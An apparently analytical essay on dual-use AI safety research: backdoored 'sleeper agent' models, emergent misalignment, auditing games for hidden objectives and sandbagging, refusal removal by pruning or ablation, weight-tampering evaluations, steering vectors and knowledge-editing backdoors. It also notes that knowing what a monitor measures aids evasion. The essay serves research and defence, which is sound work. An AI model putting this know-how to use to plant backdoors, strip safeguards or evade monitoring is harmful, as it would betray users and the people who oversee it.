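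score = h · (μ₁ − μ₂)

Here h is the activation at the end of a new prompt, and μ₁ and μ₂ are average activations for opposite answers to simple questions. Anthropic's score had an AUROC of 99.3% using a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with no and once with yes. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so random guessing would get 50%. The question mentioned neither code nor dates, so a developer could use this detector without knowing the trigger.

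But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent in these models. Anthropic suspects the way it inserted the backdoor may have caused this, and says models that become deceptive naturally might not show the same pattern.

Microsoft has also used the work for defence, citing Anthropic's finding that safety training failed to remove backdoors when it announced its backdoor scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so those examples can be extracted.

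### How bad code produced a hostile model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model can become broadly hostile without anyone training it to be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

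In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on that data did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The difference was in what the answer implied about the assistant, because giving a user insecure code is deceptive unless they asked for it.

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest models that would show the effect, found it in models with as few as 500 million weights, and released the models they made. Small models let researchers without a large computing budget study the problem. Their 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a model damaged by its training can give alarming answers that don't reflect misalignment.

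Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the original result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in each subject produced misalignment. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, even though it supplies only a score for each answer and no examples to imitate. The team took this as a sign that the model already had some representation of a misaligned character and needed little information to adopt it.

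### Finding the misaligned character and reversing the damage

To look for that representation, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models.

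The team proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them nasty. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character than from a helpful one, so training on it strengthens the nasty character, which also behaves badly on other subjects. Betley's educational control fits this explanation, since a helpful character would also give a teacher insecure code for a class.

Changes in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from its aligned ones. The feature also gave an early warning, since it was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared in that test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

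The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on 120 examples of secure code (a table in the same paper gives 200). Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead, which was unrelated to the original fault, brought the figure down to 0.5%. The team warns that other kinds of misalignment may not be this easy to remove, and the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were much harder to remove. Ordinary training can correct emergent misalignment because it shows up on ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor shows up only with its trigger.

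Later work supports parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misaligned training strengthened the same kinds of feature in several models, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) used the finding as a defence. It identifies a small set of features that control emergent misalignment and reduces that misalignment by keeping fine-tuning from using them.

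*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training also made models misaligned, but that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the data. Reversal looked almost immediate at first. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference between the datasets, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. The researchers also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. OpenAI's 120-example cure may therefore be partly a product of its datasets, and a company that used it would be wise to retest the model after any further training.

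### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it, which tests the auditors and their tools. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. Their model had learned a list of features that supposedly earn high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and it worked those features into its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong and recommended films to people who hadn't asked. It also concealed why it did so. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective.

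People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42% of the time. Access to the training data and to interpretability tools was key to winning. Another agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic then used the agents in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4, and they found behaviours that the company described in its published assessment. This is the clearest case of model organisms helping to audit a model that people use.

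Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used Llama 3.3 70B to make a public version of the flawed model. Simple methods that relied only on talking to the model failed to uncover its objective. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but the team is unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditor uncover the objective.

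Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 flawed models in *AuditBench* (February 2026), because a single model can't show whether a tool works in general. They took 14 hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into four models, using a different method for each model. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

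| Tools available to the agent | Investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus conversations recorded by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse at investigating. For instance, steering models towards honesty led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. Interpretability tools generally performed worse than the best chat-based ones, though they helped in some cases. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

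How the researchers trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A company that tested its auditing methods only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well they work. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar in medical models with planted biases. All three of its interpretability tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding age bias. Models that tended to mention their bias were much easier to detect.

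Auditors have done better against flaws that a model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on two harmless models and three that the team had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models and one team of auditors, who looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Its researchers likewise say that the game can reveal weaknesses in a method but can't provide quantitative guarantees.

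### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to model organisms is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of what a model represents, while a flaw that developed over long training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. Anthropic's 99.3% detector may be an example of this problem.

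The objection is much weaker when the worry is sabotage. A saboteur would plant a flaw deliberately, as the researchers did, so the model organism is close to what a saboteur would make. This also makes it closer to a recipe. Research on model organisms is probably most relevant to sabotage, which is also the threat it is most likely to assist.

### What an attacker would gain

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to behave badly, and doing so has been cheap since 2023. These papers help an attacker only to the extent that they add to this ability, and how much they add depends on the attacker.

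Somebody who distributes a backdoored open-weight model needs strangers to download and trust it. Users would notice and delete a model that behaved badly all the time, but a backdoored model behaves normally until it is triggered. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that the backdoor may survive if the new owner trains the model further. People download thousands of modified models from strangers, including abliterated ones, so a distribution channel already exists.

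Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, made a model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. She used only ten poisoned examples, and it took about an hour and cost less than $100. When planting a backdoor is this cheap, a distributor's main problem is getting people to use the model, which research on model organisms doesn't solve. Satoshi Matsuoka writes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that ordinary malware in a model's files is easier to make reliable than a learned backdoor, but standard security tools can detect it more easily.

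The harm also depends on what the model is allowed to do. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored model to leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, it encounters the trigger, it has permission to act, it has a way to send data out, and someone is able to receive the data. A model that only chats can still give bad advice or write unsafe code, but an agent with passwords and an internet connection can do damage without a person acting on its output.

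An insider at an AI company would gain more. The company tests its models before release, so it would probably catch crude bad behaviour, and it may keep training them for months after the insider has tampered with them. But if the insider could plant a behaviour that survived later training and that the model wouldn't disclose when asked, they could influence every user of a major product. The *AuditBench* results suggest that current auditing agents would often miss such a behaviour. The insider would already know how to train models, but the research would save them a good deal of trial and error.

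Someone who can edit a model's weights may be able to misalign it without any training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that an altered agent behaves normally in standard safety tests but runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears. The attacker has to be able to change the stored weights, but an outsider could get that access through a compromised account or storage system.

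A saboteur with no access to the weights might instead try to corrupt a company's model through its fine-tuning data. Emergent misalignment seems useful for this because the data can look mistaken rather than malicious. Wang and colleagues name this as a risk for fine-tuning services, whose filters screen for openly malicious examples. In their experiments, the model became misaligned only when a large part of the data was bad, though they warn that other poisoning methods need much less. The resulting model was also openly hostile, so the company would probably notice and could try the same quick fix that worked for OpenAI.

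Emergent misalignment would not help a criminal who just wants an assistant. Fine-tuning attacks and abliteration already produce models that do as they are told, which are more useful than a model that suggests robbing banks to users who need money.

### What the teams released

The teams have shared their materials fairly openly. Betley's team made its training set from the *Sleeper Agents* data, so at least some of it was available to others within about a year. Turner's team released its models, and OpenAI's paper describes its data and the templates used to generate it in an appendix. The public version of the auditing-game model came with its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues argued that methods developed during the original game had already improved audits of real models, and that the field would progress faster if more people had flawed models to practise on. The *AuditBench*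 release included the models, their training data and the software that produced them.

The finished *AuditBench* models would be of little use to an attacker, because they play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and most of their flaws, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, are poorly suited to an attack. The software and training data are more sensitive, since someone could adapt them to a behaviour of their choice, and concealment is the part an attacker would find hardest to work out alone. But outside researchers need realistic, well-hidden flaws to find out which auditing tools fail, and they couldn't have checked the results without the models. Releasing the models without the software that made them would have kept most of that benefit.

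### Whether anyone has used the recipes

Evidence of misuse is hard to find. Microsoft told Help Net Security that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Matsuoka found no publicly documented attack up to 5 August 2026 that began with a dormant flaw in AI agents and ended in large-scale destruction, although each step had occurred separately in experiments or real incidents. A smaller attack with a backdoored model wouldn't meet those criteria, and a backdoor that worked as intended might never be discovered.

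Security specialists disagree about how worried to be. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, said that the research justified preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He also questioned Microsoft's advice to have AI agents inspect the weights of other models, because the company gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

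Microsoft's other advice is to compare a model with its original weights, which it considers the only reliable way to detect this kind of edit. That protects a company against tampering between the developer and the company's servers, as long as the company can get a trustworthy copy of the original. It doesn't help if an insider altered the model before release, because then the official copy contains the backdoor too.

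## Do white-box attacks reveal fragility or create it?

Researchers who publish attacks on open weights usually argue that they have only reported a weakness in the weights the developer released, which would exist whether or not anyone wrote about it. A critic can reply that a weakness is not a practical threat until people can easily exploit it, and that publishing the attack lets them do so.

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that the flaw existed before the paper, that people already knew about it, and that many people could already exploit it. A flaw can exist in a model for years before anyone notices it, and experts can know about a flaw that hardly anyone else can exploit.

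### What safety training leaves in place

The evidence that the flaw already existed comes mainly from studies of what safety training changes inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, to produce less toxic text. DPO is a common method that takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

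Part of each layer in such a model consists of thousands of units, and together they add this to the activation:

Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming activation, kᵢ determines how strongly unit i responds to it, and vᵢ is what the unit then contributes. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into roughly zero. Lee and colleagues found units whose vᵢ made insults and obscenities more likely.

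After the training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic units were practically unchanged. Tiny changes across the network had shifted the activation x so that it triggered them less. Suppose a toxic unit has k = (1, −2). An activation of (3, 1) gives k · x = 1, so the unit responds. If training moves the activation to (3, 2), k · x becomes −1 and the unit contributes almost nothing, although k and v are the same. To check this explanation, the team made seven toxic units respond more strongly, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458 without hurting the model's fluency.

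*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, later corrected this account. It found that toxic units explained only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement in four models. The rest came from small shifts across all the units, some of which pushed towards toxicity. The toxic units mattered most in GPT-2 and far less in Llama 3.1 8B, so the quick reversal might not work as well in larger models. But the vᵢ hardly changed in any of the four models, which supports the original claim that the training leaves the unwanted ability in place.

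Offensive language is a long way from help with a crime. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how models learn to turn down unsafe requests, though mostly in an artificial setting. They invented a simple language in which safety depends on the combination of a task and its object, as it does with "design a bike" and "design a bomb". They then trained small models on it and compared three kinds of safety training. If W is a layer's weights before safety training and ΔW is the change that the training makes, the layer afterwards computes

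(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

where a is the incoming activation. For safe requests, ΔWa was close to zero. For unsafe ones it was larger, and it pointed in directions that W alone hardly ever produces. Safety training had therefore added a small, specialised component and left the rest of the model's behaviour almost alone. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe requests that the new component barely responded. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed a similar separation between safe and unsafe requests. Developers can use this result too. When Jain and colleagues increased ΔW beyond its trained size, the least effective of the three kinds of training became much more resistant to jailbreaks.

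In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusals and for ordinary answers, then removed the roughly 3% that mattered mainly for refusals. The models went from complying with no harmful requests to complying with more than 90%, while the 7B model's average accuracy on six tests of ordinary ability fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When the team instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, regardless of their importance for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal therefore shares some weights with general ability, but enough are separate that someone can remove refusal and keep a working model.

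Three per cent of 7 billion weights is about 210 million, so "3%" understates the size of the safeguard. Developers also can't fix the problem by freezing those weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 everyday instructions while freezing the 48% of weights most important for safety. The model then answered 94% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, the same share as when they froze none. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

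Safety training can also be shallow in another sense. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer to a request u is

p(a₁ | u) × p(a₂ | u, a₁) × p(a₃ | u, a₁, a₂) × …

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Gemma and Llama 2 mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If an attacker gets the model past those tokens, for instance by prefilling them, the training does little to prevent a harmful answer.

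Later work shows that "shallow" describes the model's behavior better than its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of a harmful answer become clearer as the answer goes on. These signs appear mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn, and much less in the words of the answer itself. Safety training can also be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO did, averaged over three models. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

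Most of these experiments used small models or models that are now old, and they measured different things, but all show that common forms of safety training leave much of the underlying model intact. The research revealed this weakness and did not create it. If anyone created it, the developers did, through how they trained their models, and the staged training suggests that they could have done somewhat better.

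### Tampering as a safety test

White-box attacks can also help evaluators find out what a model might do. Testing a model only with prompts shows that it can behave at least as badly as its worst answer, but a better prompt might produce something worse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, suggest modifying the model as well, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect. They note that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release don't mention tampering.

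The team used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, which gave them 65 models to attack. Five of their attacks used prompts and six changed the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the models. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
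|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting appeared to remove nearly all of the hazardous knowledge when models were tested only with prompts, but tampering brought back most of it. Every method that left the model usable failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. TAR held up much better, but its models often had trouble writing fluently. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models may have learned a little from the attack itself. But 128 examples or fewer is very little material to learn a subject from, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the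 models.

The results also suggest that a company could tamper with its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 models.

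The estimate has no guarantee behind it, however. By definition,

worst result found with prompts ≤ worst result possible with prompts

Fine-tuning usually exceeds the left-hand side but isn't guaranteed to exceed the right-hand side, and in five models the private attack was more successful than fine-tuning. A tampering test therefore can't prove that a model is safe. It can also make a hosted model look more dangerous than it is, because users can't change the model's weights. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B. Che and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how to turn the test results into a recommendation.

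One of their findings supports the view that attacks expose a weakness already in the model. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the models. If each attack had created a separate problem, the attacks' results would probably have had less in common. But a company can run these tests privately with attacks that are already public, so the value of tampering as a test doesn't by itself justify publishing a new attack.

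### What people already knew

Gade and colleagues mentioned hobbyist models without guardrails in autumn 2023, about six months before the forum post on the refusal direction. Abliteration didn't exist yet, so the hobbyists must have used some kind of training. Their models show that people wanted chat models that didn't refuse and that some could already make them. Arditi and colleagues could fairly write in 2024 that it was "already widely known" that fine-tuning could jailbreak open weights.

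The older models don't show that anyone knew how refusal worked or how little it took to disable it. Even the hobbyists' best-known version of Llama 2 13B still refused some harmful requests. Neither developers nor attackers had known that 3% of the weights, or one direction, could matter so much to refusal.

Other researchers were getting close to the refusal direction, though. Arditi and colleagues cite a team that got around refusals by adding steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour. Another team had weakened refusals by switching off selected neurons in each layer. Somebody else would probably have found the direction before long. This makes any one paper less important, but it is a poor defence of the field, because every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

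The claim that papers only report what is already there holds up well for the general weakness, which was known before publication. But publication also revealed the mechanism, which was not known, and whether that mattered depends on what people could do with it.

### What publication made usable

The lower price of removing refusals is weaker evidence than it looks that publication created a threat. The refusal direction made removal much cheaper, but within months fine-tuning cost even less, so the price would have collapsed anyway.

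The reduction in the data and skill required is better evidence, since abliteration needs no harmful answers to train on and software now automates most of the process. Thousands of modified models appeared after the method became public. The timing alone doesn't prove that the paper caused them, but the people who built the first tools worked directly from its method.

Wei and colleagues' paper is a useful comparison because it exposed a similar weakness in some of the same models and came out in February 2024, two months before the post on the refusal direction. The team also released its code. They argued that there was "no marginal increased risk" because Meta had already released a version of Llama 2 without safety training, and because fine-tuning was already a cheap way to jailbreak a model. The first argument is weak, as it was for Arditi's team, because a base model is a poor substitute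 for a chat model that doesn't refuse. The second seems right. Their method was more complicated than directional ablation and did more damage to the model's other abilities, so attackers had little reason to prefer it to fine-tuning. Young's 2026 review of ways to remove refusals cited their result to explain why small edits may be enough, whereas the refusal direction had by then led to a whole family of methods and tools.

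This is only one comparison, and the two papers differ in several ways. Still, it suggests that announcing a weakness doesn't make an attack widespread unless the attack is also easy to repeat and leaves a model worth using, conditions that the refusal-direction attack met.

The view that papers reveal fragility is therefore right that the flaws already existed, and mostly right that they were already known. The view that papers create a threat is right that they let many more people exploit the flaws, at least for the refusal direction. That effect is smaller than it may seem, because one skilled person could already fine-tune a model and share the result with everyone else. But after publication, people who couldn't have done that work themselves could modify nearly any new open-weight model soon after its release. Researchers who did not create a flaw can still bear some responsibility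 for how many people are able to use it.

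## Why tools for controlling models serve both sides

Abliteration spread because it was easy to copy and left the model useful. There is also a more general reason to expect any tool for controlling a model from the inside to help attackers as well as defenders. To strengthen a behaviour, a researcher has to find what controls it inside the model, such as a direction in activation space or a few of the weights. Anyone who knows this can also weaken the behaviour by making the opposite change. If this is right, a researcher who learns how to make a model more honest also learns how to make it less honest.

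### One vector, two signs

Barez and colleagues illustrate steering vectors with a medical chatbot that is too eager to agree. A patient who briefly passed out at home asks what to do, and the chatbot recommends going to hospital. When the patient suggests it was only stress, the chatbot gives in. To correct this, a developer collects pairs of statements, one that keeps to an honest assessment and one that changes the answer to please the user. Subtracting the average activation for the second kind from the average for the first gives a vector v. The developer adds v to the activation h at one layer while the chatbot writes its reply:

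h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α should make the chatbot keep to its advice, and a negative one should make it give in even sooner. Steering changes the activation's dot product with v by an amount proportional to α:

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α(v · v)

Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (2, −1), so h · v is 2. Adding v gives (5, 3) and raises the dot product to 7, while subtracting it gives (1, 5) and lowers it to −3. Either way, the dot product changes by 5.

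Adding a steering vector and subtracting it may not change a model's behaviour by equal amounts, because later layers don't respond to every change in proportion. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers steered a model with vectors for personality traits. Adding a vector strengthened the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, but for some traits the two effects were unequal.

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) made this kind of control easy to apply to new traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a trait's name and description. Another model writes instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it. The target model answers questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under the two sets.

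A vector can represent a harmful trait as easily as a good one. The original study extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding such vectors induced misalignment and subtracting them suppressed it. The textbook describes a model that gives slightly less ethical advice when the "evil" vector is applied at low strength. At higher strengths, the model suggests manipulation and deception, and eventually it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

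Besides steering a model with a persona vector, a developer can measure how far the activation at the end of a prompt extends along the vector, which predicts how strongly the reply will show the corresponding trait. A related measurement flags training examples that are likely to change a model's character, including some that ordinary filters miss. An attacker trying to corrupt a model could use the same measurement to decide which examples to keep. Knowing what a monitor measures can also help someone evade it.

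Developers can also keep a model from learning a trait by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the training data, and if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change to produce it. So whether someone adds or subtracts a vector doesn't show whether they are protecting the model or corrupting it.

### Which traits steering can move

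Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to steer Qwen3-8B and the smaller gpt-oss model toward each of 53 traits. An automatic judge scored how strongly each answer showed a trait, from 0 to 100. Steering clearly strengthened 28 traits in Qwen3 and 18 in gpt-oss. The models already showed most of the other traits strongly, such as patience and empathy, and steering barely changed those. Some of the largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

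A psychologist who had not seen the results rated 17 traits a model might show towards a patient and considered seven desirable. The six traits that both models showed by default were all among those seven. Steering therefore mostly strengthened behaviour that the models' training had discouraged or left undeveloped.

The experiment can't establish that persona vectors help attackers more than defenders. A trait counted as a default only if it already scored at least 70, so steering could add at most 30 points. Zeng and colleagues also did not systematically test subtracting the vectors, so their results don't show how well a developer could suppress sycophancy or a saboteur could suppress empathy.

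The model gpt-oss refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector for the trait "evil". The team instead computed the vector from a public variant that someone had fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil peaked at about 62, but individual results varied widely. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, and then refused.

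Zeng and colleagues withheld the vector, the examples used to produce it and any step-by-step jailbreak prompts. This was sensible, but the vector would have been little help to most attackers, since anyone who can download the variant already has a model that behaves badly.

### Correcting a fact or planting one

Knowledge editing changes chosen facts in a model while trying to leave everything else alone. Developers want it because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. One well-known method, ROME, first looks for the place where the model stores a fact. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers add noise to a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. The layer that does most to bring back the answer is the one to edit. In simplified form, the edit changes a weight matrix W so that an incoming activation x produces

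W′x = Wx + (k · x)u

Here k is a vector that matches the subject of the fact, and u pushes the model towards the new answer. If the input x is orthogonal to k, then k · x is zero and the output stays the same. The formula is the same whether the new answer is true or false.

Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could use ROME, a model-editing method, to remove a backdoor that makes a web service reveal its administrator's password. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, review research that used editing to plant backdoors. One method, BadEdit, did this with as few as 15 poisoned samples and about two minutes of computing. They give the example of a backdoor that makes a bank's model approve any loan application containing a particular phrase.

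Editing can also plant false claims. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen and Huang (2024) found that it could insert both commonsense and obscure falsehoods, and that the commonsense ones were easier to insert. In a separate test, inserting a single biased sentence made a model's answers more biased even on unrelated subjects. In work reviewed by Youssef and colleagues, other researchers used ROME to insert an unethical answer, and the model then gave more unethical answers on other topics. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a newer method for planting backdoors that can evade a model's tendency to fall back on a safe reply.

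Knowledge editing supports the symmetry argument better than steering does, because developers and attackers want similar qualities in an edit. Developers want an edit to work however a user phrases the question and to change nothing else. Attackers want the same reliability and few side effects, because a model that gets worse at other things may arouse suspicion. On GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time and carried it over to reworded questions 88.1% of the time. Early methods often damaged a model's general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced this problem, and warn that more precise editing makes undetected attacks more likely.

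Defenders are worse at detecting edits to a model than attackers are at making them. In 2025, Youssef and colleagues reported that simple classifiers could often distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's internal state. The classifiers did worse on edits from methods that train a second network to predict the weight changes, and they could check only facts that someone supplied. By then, researchers had reversed only edits made through the prompt, which don't change the weights.

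### Who gets to use the controls

A tool that works in both directions can still benefit one side more than the other. On a hosted model, only the provider can add a steering vector or edit the weights. An outsider may know which vector would make the model more sycophantic and still have no way to add it. The main exception is an employee with access to the weights, a possibility that Youssef and colleagues also raise.

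Whoever last changes a copy of an open-weight model decides how that copy behaves. A developer can suppress a trait before release, but anyone who downloads the model can strengthen that trait again. A hospital could use the same freedom to make its own copy less sycophantic.

People who download a copy that someone else has edited are in a worse position. They have full access to the weights and could change the model back, but they may not know that anything is wrong. Youssef and colleagues describe a model that is advertised as good at summarising news, and is, but that also contains edits favouring a political view. A journalist might use it to improve an article, whose readers would not know that a model was involved.

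The two sides also need different levels of reliability. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to compute them, and Barez and colleagues note that a vector can stop working without producing an error message. The developer of the medical chatbot needs the correction to work for every patient, including those who write in slang or another language, and may never learn where it failed. Someone steering a model towards harmful answers can see each failure and try again.

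Attackers who have a model's weights have alternatives to steering. According to the textbook, fine-tuning shapes a model's character more effectively than steering does and can instil any trait, good or bad. Barez and colleagues add that ordinary prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that act on the model's internals. If being useful for both good and harm were enough reason to withhold a tool, researchers would have to stop publishing ordinary training methods too. Knowledge editing probably gives attackers more than steering does, because it can change one fact from a single example and leave the rest of the model looking normal.

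Youssef and colleagues suggest that developers could try to gain an advantage over attackers by building models that lose their general abilities when someone makes a harmful edit without a private key. They admit that this may be hard. The record of tamper-resistant safeguards so far gives little reason to expect it soon.

### The case for a defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that many interpretability tools help safety more than they help its opponents. But he uses "dual use" to mean that the research might speed up AI capabilities, not that criminals might misuse it.

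Hobbhahn compares interpretability research with biology. Researchers who create a dangerous virus to study defences are certain to have a virus but may not get a vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or better ventilation, protects people without creating a new threat. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is usually more like the broad vaccine. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can act immediately, whereas using the same insight to build a more capable model takes further work. Developers can also use such tools during training, before deployment. He considers interpretability close to necessary for alignment but not for capabilities, because engineers can improve performance by trial and error without understanding why a change works.

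Hobbhahn makes exceptions. He thinks general methods have a clearer advantage than a very good understanding of one phenomenon, which might have almost none. He cites Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data, as an example of a possible risk. Nanda replied that such work was among the least worrying because it concerned toy models. Hobbhahn agreed that publishing it was right on balance, and suggested that researchers could share riskier results with a select group.

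The argument is weaker for misuse. Attackers could use the refusal direction immediately, while defenders needed further work and still have no dependable way to protect downloaded models. That finding also fits his exception for a detailed understanding of one phenomenon. The advantage is more convincing for a hosted model, where the provider can use what it learns and outsiders can't change the activations.

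### When success might be a reason for secrecy

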